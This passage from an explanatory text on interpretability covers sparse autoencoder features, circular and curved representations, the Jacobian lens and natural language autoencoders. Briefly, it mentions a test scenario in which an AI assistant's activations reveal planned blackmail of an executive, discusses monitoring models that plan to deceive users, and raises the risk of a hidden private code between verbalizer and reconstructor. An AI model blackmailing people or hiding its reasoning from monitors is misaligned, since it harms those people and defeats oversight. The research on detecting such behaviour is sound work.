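Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find what they call canonical units, meaning a single, complete set of features that have no smaller parts. To test completeness, they added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. A GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 items has a feature for "make sure" that has no counterpart in a dictionary with 768. Adding all the features that lacked a close match reduced the smaller dictionary's error by almost 10%, so it had been missing information. Dictionaries of the same size were much more alike, with a close match for 94% of features. Features are therefore fairly stable at a given dictionary size, but nothing in the model determines which size to use.

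Large dictionaries can also combine features. The sparsity penalty favours a single item for "blue square" over separate items for "blue" and "square", just as it favoured a single item for French recipes in the toy model. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the features of the first. An ordinary SAE rebuilds activations, but this "meta-SAE" rebuilds the directions in another SAE's dictionary. It had 49,152 directions from a GPT-2 dictionary to rebuild and only 2,304 items to do it with, and it used about four items for each direction. GPT-4o-mini labelled the original features from texts that activate them. It then labelled each item of the meta-SAE by what the features containing it have in common. Three of the results were:

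| Feature | Parts |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | famous people; scientists and their work; electricity; astronomy and space; German; a capital E at the start of a word |
| Rugby | Ireland; sports; leagues in sport; actions and activities; an R at the start of a word |
| Android operating system | operating systems; Californian cities; mobile phones |

Most of the parts in these lists are things that texts about the subject tend to mention, and two are about spelling. "Californian cities", for example, is presumably there because Google, which develops Android, is based in one. The lists are not definitions, though they look a little like Katz and Fodor's entry for "bachelor". Few of the parts are necessary. Einstein would still have been Einstein if he had become an unknown violinist, and people play rugby far from Ireland. The parts aren't sufficient either. Johann Encke, a German astronomer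 with a comet named after him, fits everything in the first row except perhaps electricity.

The meta-SAE also recovers only 55% of the variation among the directions. The other 45% could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from Encke. If so, the parts it finds would be correct but would leave out the most important one.

The parts carry information about the feature. When GPT-4o-mini was given the labels of a feature's parts and asked to choose the feature's own label from five options, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the other four labels belonged to random features, so "scientist" and "German" would usually be enough to pick out Einstein. A choice between Einstein and Max Planck would have better tested whether the parts identify Einstein.

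The parts also resemble features that a small SAE learns. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from an ordinary SAE of similar size, the meta-SAE rebuilt the features only slightly less well. This is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries are combinations of features in smaller ones. But the smaller dictionary's features aren't necessarily semantic primitives, since they also depend on the chosen dictionary size. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

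### Days of the week on a circle

The features described so far are each a single direction that varies only in strength. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that some features need at least two dimensions. They call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation turns it into two statistically independent features, or into two features that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, for example, so a location feature could be a pair of simpler ones. A position on a circle can't be split this way. Its two coordinates are not independent, because the vertical one must be zero when the horizontal one is at its maximum, and both are usually active together.

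Engels and colleagues found such circles by grouping SAE features with similar directions and rebuilding activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week came out in order around a circle, as did the months. If Monday is day 0, day $a$ is at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{7}\right)$$

so each day is about 51° further round than the last. The circle has meaningful positions between the days, too. Mistral's activations for "very late on Monday" lie closer to Tuesday than those for plain "Monday". Engels and colleagues found few other shapes that they could interpret, and they don't know whether there are few to find or whether their method misses them.

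A circle suits arithmetic with days because the days repeat. Counting Monday as day 0, Friday is day 4, and four days later is day 8, which is one full turn plus one day, or Tuesday. The researchers gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. To test whether the models use the circle, the researchers moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average value. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

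In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B solves calendar problems by ordinary addition, rather than by turning around a circle of days or months. To work out six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. They showed this by copying part of the model's internal state from one problem to another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from "six months after August" into a sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. The same 28 neurons do much of the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Even on month problems that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, it had computed the right sum (here 30) in 63% of the tests.

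The two results are compatible. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day before the addition, so their experiment shows that the model reads the day from the circle, but not how it adds. Feucht and colleagues also found the circle for the starting day or month, but the circle for the answer became clear only several layers after the addition. They tested only Llama 3.1, and other models may well add by rotation. Still, a description like "days of the week, arranged in a circle" encourages readers to guess that the model adds by rotation, which is wrong for Llama 3.1.

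### Counting the characters in a line

Many texts in a model's training data have a maximum line width, so the model has to track the current line's length to predict where the line will break. If the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42, the word "tin" still fits after a space, but "aluminum" doesn't. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, although it receives only tokens, not an image of the page.

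Researchers found ten features that track the length of the current line in characters, each active over a range that overlaps with the next. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and the next from about 45 to 65. The researchers also averaged the model's activations for each length from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Each feature marks a place along the curve, and the model's estimate of the length depends on which two or three features are active and how strongly. When the researchers changed the position on the curve, this changed whether the model broke the line.

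A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep 150 line lengths distinguishable using vectors of similar length. A straight line would need either very long vectors for the large numbers or very small gaps between neighbours. A curve also makes it easy to compare the current length with the line width. Some attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier tokens, rotate one curve so that each current length lines up with a slightly greater line width. The match is strongest just before the line is full. A single head of this kind would not distinguish 5 characters left from 17, so the model combines several that peak at different distances.

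Gurnee and colleagues say they could not have worked this out without starting from SAE-like features, but the features were hard to interpret one at a time. Dozens seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and the texts that activated them did not make the differences clear. The researchers could tell them apart only after testing them on artificial text with controlled line widths. This is again the problem of shared labels, made harder because nothing in a typical excerpt would prompt a labelling model to count characters.

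### What a word for one piece leaves out

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how SAEs handle such curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* Ideally, a few features would span the space containing the whole curve, and the same few would be active at every point on it. At the other extreme, each feature would cover only one stretch of the curve. The team trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found a mixture of the two. Rebuilding a curve took many more features than it has dimensions, and the features overlapped. In the curve for years, a typical case, some features tracked the last digit, becoming active every ten years, and others carried information about the decade.

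The year features combine better than the parts of Einstein. Within one century, a decade and a last digit determine a year. But labeling a single feature "years ending in 7", though correct, misses that 1987 comes just before 1988. Bhalla and colleagues warn that people who inspect features one by one may see no meaning in them, or a false one. They also suggest that separate training runs produce different features partly because there are many equally good ways to tile a curve. The tiling need not be arbitrary, though, since Gurnee and colleagues found similar line-length features in dictionaries of several sizes.

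Weekdays show what different descriptions capture:

| Description | What it captures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| "Wednesday" | one point on the circle | the other days |
| "day of the week" | the whole quantity | order and distance |
| "days of the week, in order around a circle" | order and distance | how the model uses them |
| the same, plus "which the model turns into numbers and adds" | order, distance and one use | other uses |

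Every row is in ordinary English. "The number of characters since the last line break" is equally clear, though probably no language has a single word for it. A representation can have a complicated shape and still stand for something simple. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats a representation's shape and whether people can put its content into words as separate questions. Curves make it harder to give each feature its own short label, but they are much less of a problem for free-text descriptions of whole quantities.

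Describing a whole quantity requires first finding the features that belong to it. Bhalla and colleagues looked for features that are active together more or less often than their overall frequencies would explain. Features for neighbouring stretches of a curve are often active together less than expected, so comparing only their directions can miss the connection. The method recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had looked for, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific text. The researchers could put this group into words as soon as they saw it. They still consider the method unreliable, because many features help represent more than one thing.

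### Are word meanings built from features?

These results bear on an old philosophical dispute about word meaning. On one view, a word's meaning is made of parts, as in Katz and Fodor's dictionary. Holists think a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models seem to support holism, because they learn each word from the words around it and place words with similar meanings close together. Grindrod considers whether SAE features support the first view instead. Perhaps the vector for "king" has its position because it contains "masculine", "royal" and "leader", and its distance from "queen" is only a consequence of this. In "a toy lion", the model might remove "ferocious" from the vector for "lion" and add "cuddly".

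This view has an advantage over the older one, because a feature can contribute to a word by degrees. Definitions may have failed partly because they required each part to be present or absent. But it is unclear what it would mean for a king to have half the usual amount of "royal".

Grindrod's main reply is that the features don't look like building blocks. A random sample from a Gemma SAE includes features for air conditioning systems, sports injuries and legal citations. Larger dictionaries have far more features than a language has words, so training doesn't force them to find a basic set. Splitting, absorption and combination make this worse, because the sparsity penalty rewards narrow features. Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian dolls, train nested groups of features so that some have to be general. The most general group includes features for forms of the verb "to be", but also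 for error handling in one kind of software. Grindrod concludes that features are on the same level as words, as further points in the network of similarities, most of them without a name.

The evidence supports the negative half of this view, because the parts of "Einstein" are about as complex as ordinary words. But it doesn't show that a feature gets its meaning from its similarity to other words. Fodor's atomism fits a dictionary of separate, highly specific features at least as well, as Grindrod acknowledges.

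Holism also faces an objection from Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, which Grindrod reports. If a word's meaning depends on its relations to all the others, then any two people whose networks of relations differ slightly mean different things by every word. Holists reply that the meanings are still similar, but they then need a way to measure similarity. The closest word to "dog" might be "wolf" in a model trained on zoology and "hamster" in one trained on pet-shop websites. We can calculate precise distances in either model, but we still don't know which distances are the right ones.

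Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, answer by comparing words' neighbours instead of their positions. The more the nearest words to "dog" are the same in two models, the more similarly the models capture its meaning, even if their spaces have different numbers of dimensions. This makes similarity across models measurable. It is less clear what to say when the neighbours differ, because "dog" would then have different meanings in the zoology model and the pet-shop model, and nothing would determine which is correct.

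Adding features to the network creates another problem, so Grindrod requires that features be countable. A feature is a direction, and between any two directions there is always a third. If every direction counted as a feature, the features would form a continuum, and he doubts that a network of separate points could represent that. He answers that most directions mean nothing. We shouldn't expect a meaningful feature halfway between those for salt and air conditioning, or even between the neighbouring features for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall.

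That is plausible for salt and air conditioning, but not for days of the week, where a point between Monday and Tuesday can represent late Monday. Grindrod allows for some exceptions, such as the shifting threshold for "tall". A better fix might be to count each whole quantity as one feature, so that the week is a single feature and the days are positions within it. The features would then be countable again, but similarity would no longer fully explain what they mean. Tuesday and Thursday are equally close to Wednesday, and the distances around the circle would be the same if the week ran backwards. To compute which day comes two days after Monday, a model also needs to represent the direction of the week.

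## Breaking activations into single words: the Jacobian lens

An SAE learns the items in its dictionary during training, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each one means. They could instead start from a list of words, so that every item already has a name, and find a vector for each word. They could then measure how much of an activation a few of these vectors can rebuild. If words are the basic units of what a model represents, a few vectors should rebuild most of any activation.

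*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) tried this on CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one shared space. Its vocabulary consists of 10,000 common words and 5,000 common two-word phrases. CLIP turns each of these into a vector $d_j$, and for an image with the vector $a$, SpLiCE looks for weights $c_j \geq 0$ that make this quantity small:

$$\Big\|a - \sum_j c_j d_j\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j c_j$$

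*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out that this is almost the training objective of an SAE, except that the dictionary is fixed and only the weights vary. A photo of a fire engine might have large weights on "truck" and "red" and a small weight on "ladder".

CLIP supplies the word vectors, because it can encode a word as easily as an image. But in the middle layers of a language model, nobody knows in advance which direction represents which word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026 by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, presents a way to compute these directions called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

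### From an activation to a ranked list of words

Reading an activation is easy at the last layer. The model has a readout vector $u_w$ for every token $w$ in its vocabulary. It multiplies this vector entry by entry with the final activation and adds up the products. A higher total makes $w$ more likely to come next. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same readout vectors to earlier layers. This assumes that a word such as "spider" has the same direction in every layer, which is roughly right near the end of the network but wrong in earlier layers.

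The J-lens corrects for the change of direction. If we nudge the activation at layer $\ell$ slightly, the nudge passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activations at this position in the text and at later ones. For small nudges the shift is proportional to the nudge, and a table of numbers called the Jacobian gives the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues computed it on 1,000 passages of text and averaged over passages, over the position $t$ of the nudge, and over every position $t'$ from there on:

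$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one context. Strengthening a direction for France might favour "Paris" where the text asks for a capital and "euro" where it asks for a currency. Over a thousand unrelated passages these effects should mostly wash out and leave a general tendency to say "France". To read an activation $h$, we apply the averaged table and then the model's usual output steps:

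$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ contains all the readout vectors, "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The top-ranked words are those that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

Apart from the rescaling, the score of a token is $u_w \cdot (J_\ell h)$, which equals $(J_\ell^\top u_w) \cdot h$. So each token has its own direction at layer $\ell$, which *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) writes as

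$$v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$$

This is the token's J-lens vector. For example, suppose activations have two numbers, the readout vector for "spider" is (1, 0), and the later layers turn (a, b) into (2b, a). The J-lens vector for "spider" is then (0, 2). For the activation (0.1, 1), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0.1, while the J-lens gives it a score of 2.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, "spider" appears in the middle layers when the model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activation's components along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar two-step questions, swaps like this produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

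Other people have reproduced the basic finding on open models. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, tries a similar prompt on the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. The J-lens's top word is "spiders" in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. Neuronpedia offers fitted lenses for 36 models and notes that swaps are easy to overdo in the smaller models.

It is less clear how much better the J-lens is than the logit lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used both to look for tokens that the model Minerva-7B suppressed. The J-lens did better in all four cases where their results differed, but four coin flips would all land the same way one time in eight. In an amateur test on GPT-2 small and medium, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next token in 33 of 34 layers. That alone would not be surprising, since the J-lens was also the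 worst next-token predictor in Claude, where it still beat the logit lens at finding unspoken steps in all six sets of prompts. But the J-lens also did worse on later tokens in the GPT-2 test, so it may work poorly on small models.

### About twenty-five words at a time

A vocabulary can easily have 100,000 tokens, many more than an activation has numbers. If we could use as many word vectors as we liked, with positive and negative weights, we could typically rebuild any activation exactly and in endlessly many ways. The result would tell us nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only short sums without negative weights:

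$$h \approx \sum_{w \in S} a_w v_w, \qquad a_w \geq 0, \quad S \text{ has at most } k \text{ tokens}$$

They usually set $k$ to 25 or less. The "J-space" is the set of all vectors that such a sum can produce exactly. An activation's J-space component, or word part for short, is the point in the J-space closest to the activation, and the rest of the activation is the remainder.

The number 25 comes from adding word vectors one at a time until the next one improves the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. The median count in the middle layers is about 25. But the neuroscientists Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) suggest in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the words overlap and amount to only a few coherent ideas.

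An experiment with word lists supports them. After Claude has read only "shark", the J-lens shows "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". When the words in a list are unrelated, the lens shows only about six of those read so far at any point, and one or two in any single layer. When the list is 80 words from one category, the lens shows nearly all of them after the first few, including those the model hasn't read yet. Most likely, the model represents the category, and the lens shows it as a list of members. If so, "whale" is not a basic unit of the model's thought, much as "cradle" was not what Mu and Andreas's neuron for vertical rails represented.

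### A small part with a large effect

In the middle layers, the best 25 or so word vectors explain at most 10% of the variation in activations beyond what a random dictionary of the same size would explain. To study single concepts, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation just before Claude answered "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split the result into a word part, made of up to 16 word vectors, and a remainder. The word part accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the variance.

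This sounds smaller than it is. Variance goes with the square of length, and the word part and the remainder are at right angles. If a concept's vector has length 1 and 7% of its variance is in the word part, the two lengths are

$$\sqrt{0.07} \approx 0.26 \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{0.93} \approx 0.96$$

So the word part is about a quarter as long as the whole vector. But some of it could be due to chance, because the search picks the best few vectors from a huge number of candidates. If activations had 4,096 dimensions, the best 16 of 100,000 random directions would cover over 5% of the variance of a typical vector, so we can't tell from the percentage alone whether the word part is special.

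Swapping the two parts separately is more informative. Claude had to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers replaced the concept it had chosen with another from the same category, using only the word parts or only the remainders, and rescaled all changes to the same size. With the word parts, the new item was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders and 88% for plain J-lens vectors. The remainder is normally more than three times as long as the word part, so their effects at equal size may differ from their effects in ordinary use.

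A second experiment gives good evidence that Claude uses J-lens vectors to reason as well as to choose its words. This matters because the vectors are by construction the directions that make a model say words, so it is unsurprising that changing them changes what it says. The experiment used 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, as in the spider example. Swapping the word parts of the intermediate concepts changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainders did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant word components fixed, so the remainder seems to work mainly by bringing the words back in later layers.

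To find out what else depends on the word part, the researchers removed the ten strongest word vectors at every position, across a range of layers. They spared tokens that the model was about to say anyway. With the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's scores on various tasks looked like this:

| Almost unchanged | Well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| multiple-choice knowledge questions | trivia questions without choices |
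| finding the odd one out | completing analogies |
| finding an answer in a given text | summarising a text |
| judging whether a review is positive | translating |
| judging whether a sentence is grammatical | writing sonnets |
| | decoding a simple cipher |
| | two-step questions |

Accuracy on controlled two-step questions fell almost to zero. It fell much less on school maths problems when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

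The same fact can be on both sides of this divide. When researchers ask Claude to name an author who wrote in the language of a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in its activations changes its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But if they make the same swap and ask Claude to continue the passage, it still writes fluent Spanish.

### Is the rest of the model wordless?

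Over 90% of what a model represents lies outside the J-space, but words may still describe some of it, because the J-space contains only what a few single tokens can rebuild.

The researchers measured how sharply each of a million SAE features points towards a few tokens. At most about 15% of the features in any layer did so sharply, excluding those that merely trigger the next word. The others mostly related to syntax and bookkeeping. Examples include features for the variable in a loop that counts down, the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and section headings in academic papers. None of these has its own token, but an ordinary English phrase describes each one.

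Some things outside the J-space can still be described in one word. The researchers built a past-tense detector from the model's activations, with the word part removed. A sentence in the past tense activates this detector strongly, even when "past" is far down the J-lens ranking. The model can therefore keep track of tense without using the J-lens vector for "past".

Line length, which is also easy to describe, is another example. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with a fixed line width, no numbers show up in the J-lens, but they do when someone asks how long a line is. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changes the answer from 46 to 65 but has no effect on where the model breaks its lines.

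So a representation outside the J-space can still be easy to describe, but this does not show that all of them are. The finding that the rest is mostly bookkeeping relies on SAE features and their labels, and a label can make an unfamiliar feature look familiar. The remainder of a concept's vector might also contain things that no SAE feature captures. Even inside the J-space, some readouts make no sense to Gurnee and colleagues, who do not know whether these are noise, concepts without a token, or content they fail to recognise.

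### What a set of words leaves open

The number of possible word parts is enormous. Choosing 25 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 gives

$$\binom{100{,}000}{25} \approx \frac{(10^5)^{25}}{25!} \approx \frac{10^{125}}{1.6 \times 10^{25}} \approx 10^{100}$$

combinations, even before we consider their weights. That is more than enough to give every concept its own combination but, as with five-word strings from a list of 100 words, it doesn't give any of them the right meaning. The length of 0.26 doesn't help either, because it measures how much of a vector the words rebuild and not what they mean together. Since the words are English, readers of a J-lens list are better off than readers of Markerese, but understanding each word isn't always enough.

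Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, give the example of "the model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model". Both involve the same four concepts, but anyone monitoring a model would want to know which one it represents. Adding up directions for NSM's primes would also fail to distinguish sentences like these.

To test whether the J-space contains this information, Dawlah and colleagues used sentences in which, for example, a doctor either treats someone or is the patient. They varied the word order and the construction so that position would not reveal who was acting. They trained a simple classifier to tell from an activation whether a person was acting or acted upon. In all three open models they tested, the classifier was almost always right with the full activation. With only the word part, including the weights, it was close to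 chance and did worse than with a random subspace of the same size.

The separation isn't quite complete, because removing the ten most active word vectors specifically damaged the larger instruction-tuned Gemma model's handling of who did what, though it had no such effect on the other two models. The models clearly represent who did what to whom, but the list of words leaves most of that information out. English can express it through grammar, whereas the J-space combines words only by adding them.

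### Concepts without a token

The other obvious limitation is that tokens are an odd choice of basic word. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, points out in his invited review that many models split numbers into digits. Such a model probably still has a direction for twenty-two if it needs that number halfway through a calculation, but the J-lens has no vector for it. This is less of a problem with Claude, whose vocabulary includes two-digit numbers. When Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49.

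Swapping one concept for another can fail even when both have their own tokens, though. Swapping one country for another in Claude redirected the answer in 42 of 48 trials, while swapping number words never did so at normal strength. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or its directions for them differ from those of the number tokens.

Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B shows the opposite case. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". These appeared when the model read sentences whose genre or context was unclear, such as a line of verse that looks like prose until the line break. Steering the model away from them seemed to make it worse at working out the context. Nanda suspects that other models have similar representations, but the lens could not show them because English needs several tokens for the phrase.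 If he is right, the J-lens finds an "atom" in one model and misses it in another just because their vocabularies split text differently. This is a strong reason not to treat tokens as semantic primitives.

Several extensions give longer expressions their own vectors. For one of these, the "template lens", Gurnee and colleagues had Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words and stop just before it. They averaged the model's activations at these stopping points and adjusted for what the words have in common. The template lens shows "photosynthesis" where the J-lens shows only the fragment "phot". When the model was asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, replacing the "Tchaikovsky" vector with the "Beethoven" vector changed its answer from Russian to German. The template lens sometimes shows the answer without the intermediate steps, and someone still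 has to draw up the list of words in advance.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) avoids the list by using the model to complete the J-lens's fragments. When the lens shows "black" in a question about the boundary around an object that traps light, the model might complete this to "black hole". The paper's method, Concept Lens, then derives a vector for the phrase from how the model processes it and compares that vector with the original activation. Adding the vectors for "black" and "hole" would lose the word order, since "hole black" has the same sum.

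The researchers tested Concept Lens in five open models on 2,400 questions, each involving an unspoken concept that takes several tokens to write. It ranked the right concept in its top ten for 36.6% of questions when it started from the J-lens, and for 54.5% when it started from a variant called the R-lens. The template lens did so for 21.7%. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten for 80 to 99% of questions, depending on the model and the lens. So the activations usually matched the right phrase, and generating that phrase as a candidate was harder.

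These phrase vectors are useful, but they also weaken the case that the basic units of activations are single words. If "black hole" needs its own vector, "prompt injection" and many other phrases may too.

The "oracle lens", also from Gurnee and colleagues, doesn't use a fixed list. One trained model proposes short phrases for an activation, and another turns each phrase into a vector. The lens then rebuilds the activation from a weighted sum of the vectors. In Haiku 4.5 it explained 31% of the variance on average, but the researchers first rescaled the activations, so we can't compare this directly with the 10% for single words. In a test scenario where an AI assistant learns of an executive's affair, the J-lens showed only "black" for the possible blackmail. The oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing", which at least makes clear who the victim would be.

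## Translating activations into paragraphs: natural language autoencoders

The oracle lens describes an activation as a sum of phrases. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model instead describes the activation in several short passages of ordinary English, and another tries to rebuild it from that text alone. If the second model succeeds, the text must have contained the information needed to rebuild the activation. This is the most direct test so far of whether free text can capture the information in an activation.

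### From numbers to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use three copies of the same model. The target model stays unchanged and supplies activations from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector. A model turns each token of its prompt into a vector before processing it, and the activation replaces one of these vectors. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in total. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the chosen one. It reads the passages, and a simple learned formula turns its last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

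If $h$ is the original activation and $z$ is the text, training tries to make the average squared distance between the original and the estimate small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{reconstructor}(z)\|^2$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this error with the error of always guessing the mean activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

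Suppose the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 0.5, and their average squared distance from the reconstructions is 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore give both models a "warm start". They cut off texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write Claude's summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

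After that, training needs no more summaries. The reconstructor keeps learning by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that led to the smallest reconstruction errors. The FVE rises to between 0.6 and 0.8. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen high-end chips.

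The loss doesn't reward readable text. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE went up. The warm start prevents this, with help from a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's word choices drift from those it learned from the summaries. The researchers therefore built in the readability, and they found that readable text is enough to recover 60 to 80% of the variation.

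That is far more than the J-lens's figure of about 10%, but the two aren't comparable, because the reconstructor is most of a language model and can use what that model learned in training. If the text mentions a Korean court chronicle, the reconstructor can fill in the details that usually accompany one. The text works as "H2O" did for Riemer's chemist, by relying on the reader's extensive background knowledge.

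### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the reconstructor to edit a model's plans. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit several times.

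The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout this text, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the old and the new text into two activations, and the difference between them, $\Delta$, gave a direction from rabbits to mice. They added this direction to the model's real activation at the line break, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

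When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or more, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house". One result was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked about half the time. Other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This shows that the reconstructor can turn the word "mouse" into a direction that affects the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the original text was right, because steering towards "mouse" might produce that word whether or not the model had been planning to write "rabbit". A variant of the experiment avoids this problem by replacing the whole activation with one reconstructed from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. In the older Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning, it consistently produced "mouse", so in that case the English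 text was enough to specify the plan.

In another experiment, the researchers used a system prompt to tell Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and the user then asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and steered the model at a single token with the resulting difference in activations. Odd answers became more common, and steering in a random direction had less effect. The edit didn't mention any odd numbers that steering could have promoted directly, so the text seems to have captured something the model uses to choose its answer. However, the set-up is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Claude's public interface.

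### Right theme, wrong details

The verbalizer often makes things up. Its text about the couplet included the false claim that the prompt contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", as Anthropic points out. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a model check the verbalizer's claims against the source texts. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the passage. Claims were also more likely to be true if they appeared at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

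One reason may be that the activation doesn't contain the detail. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined an NLA for the open model Qwen 2.5 7B and found that simple classifiers recovered specific facts about a text from a single activation only about a third as well as its general topic. If an activation represents "Joseon history" but not which book, a verbalizer that has learned to write specifics has to guess the book.

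Dingeto also replaced 1,517 specific claims with false ones, one at a time. Only about 2% of the replacements made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, because the test isn't very sensitive, but the result suggests that the reconstructor relies mostly on the gist.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared the two abilities directly on another Qwen 2.5 7B checkpoint. The reconstructor turned each of several texts into a vector, and the test was whether the right text's vector was closest to the real activation. It was closest in all 320 comparisons with texts about other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with copies of the right text that had one claim made false. Guessing would give 50%, and the standard error is 6.7 points. One of these copies changed a user's question about trademark compliance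 to one about copyright. On average, making a claim false moved the rebuilt activation 0.06° further from the real one, while a light rewording that kept every claim true moved it 1.78° further.

Denamganaï had to assume that the verbalizer's original text was true. If a claim was already false before it was changed, neither version should have led to a better reconstruction, so 60.2% may be somewhat too pessimistic. Still, NLA texts pass the identification test easily, and passing it tells us little about whether any particular sentence in them is true.

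In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a judge model to reward true claims directly during the last 50 of 550 training steps, and the share of accurate claims rose substantially. When they rewarded true claims throughout training, the texts became vague and full of hedges. Vague texts are less useful to a reader, but describing something as "a Korean chronicle" may be better than naming the wrong chronicle.

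### Does the meaning carry the information?

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code in which "cheese" stands for something unrelated to cheese. The text would then look like a description but work like a bare name. One way to check is to reword the text, which keeps its meaning but should break a code.

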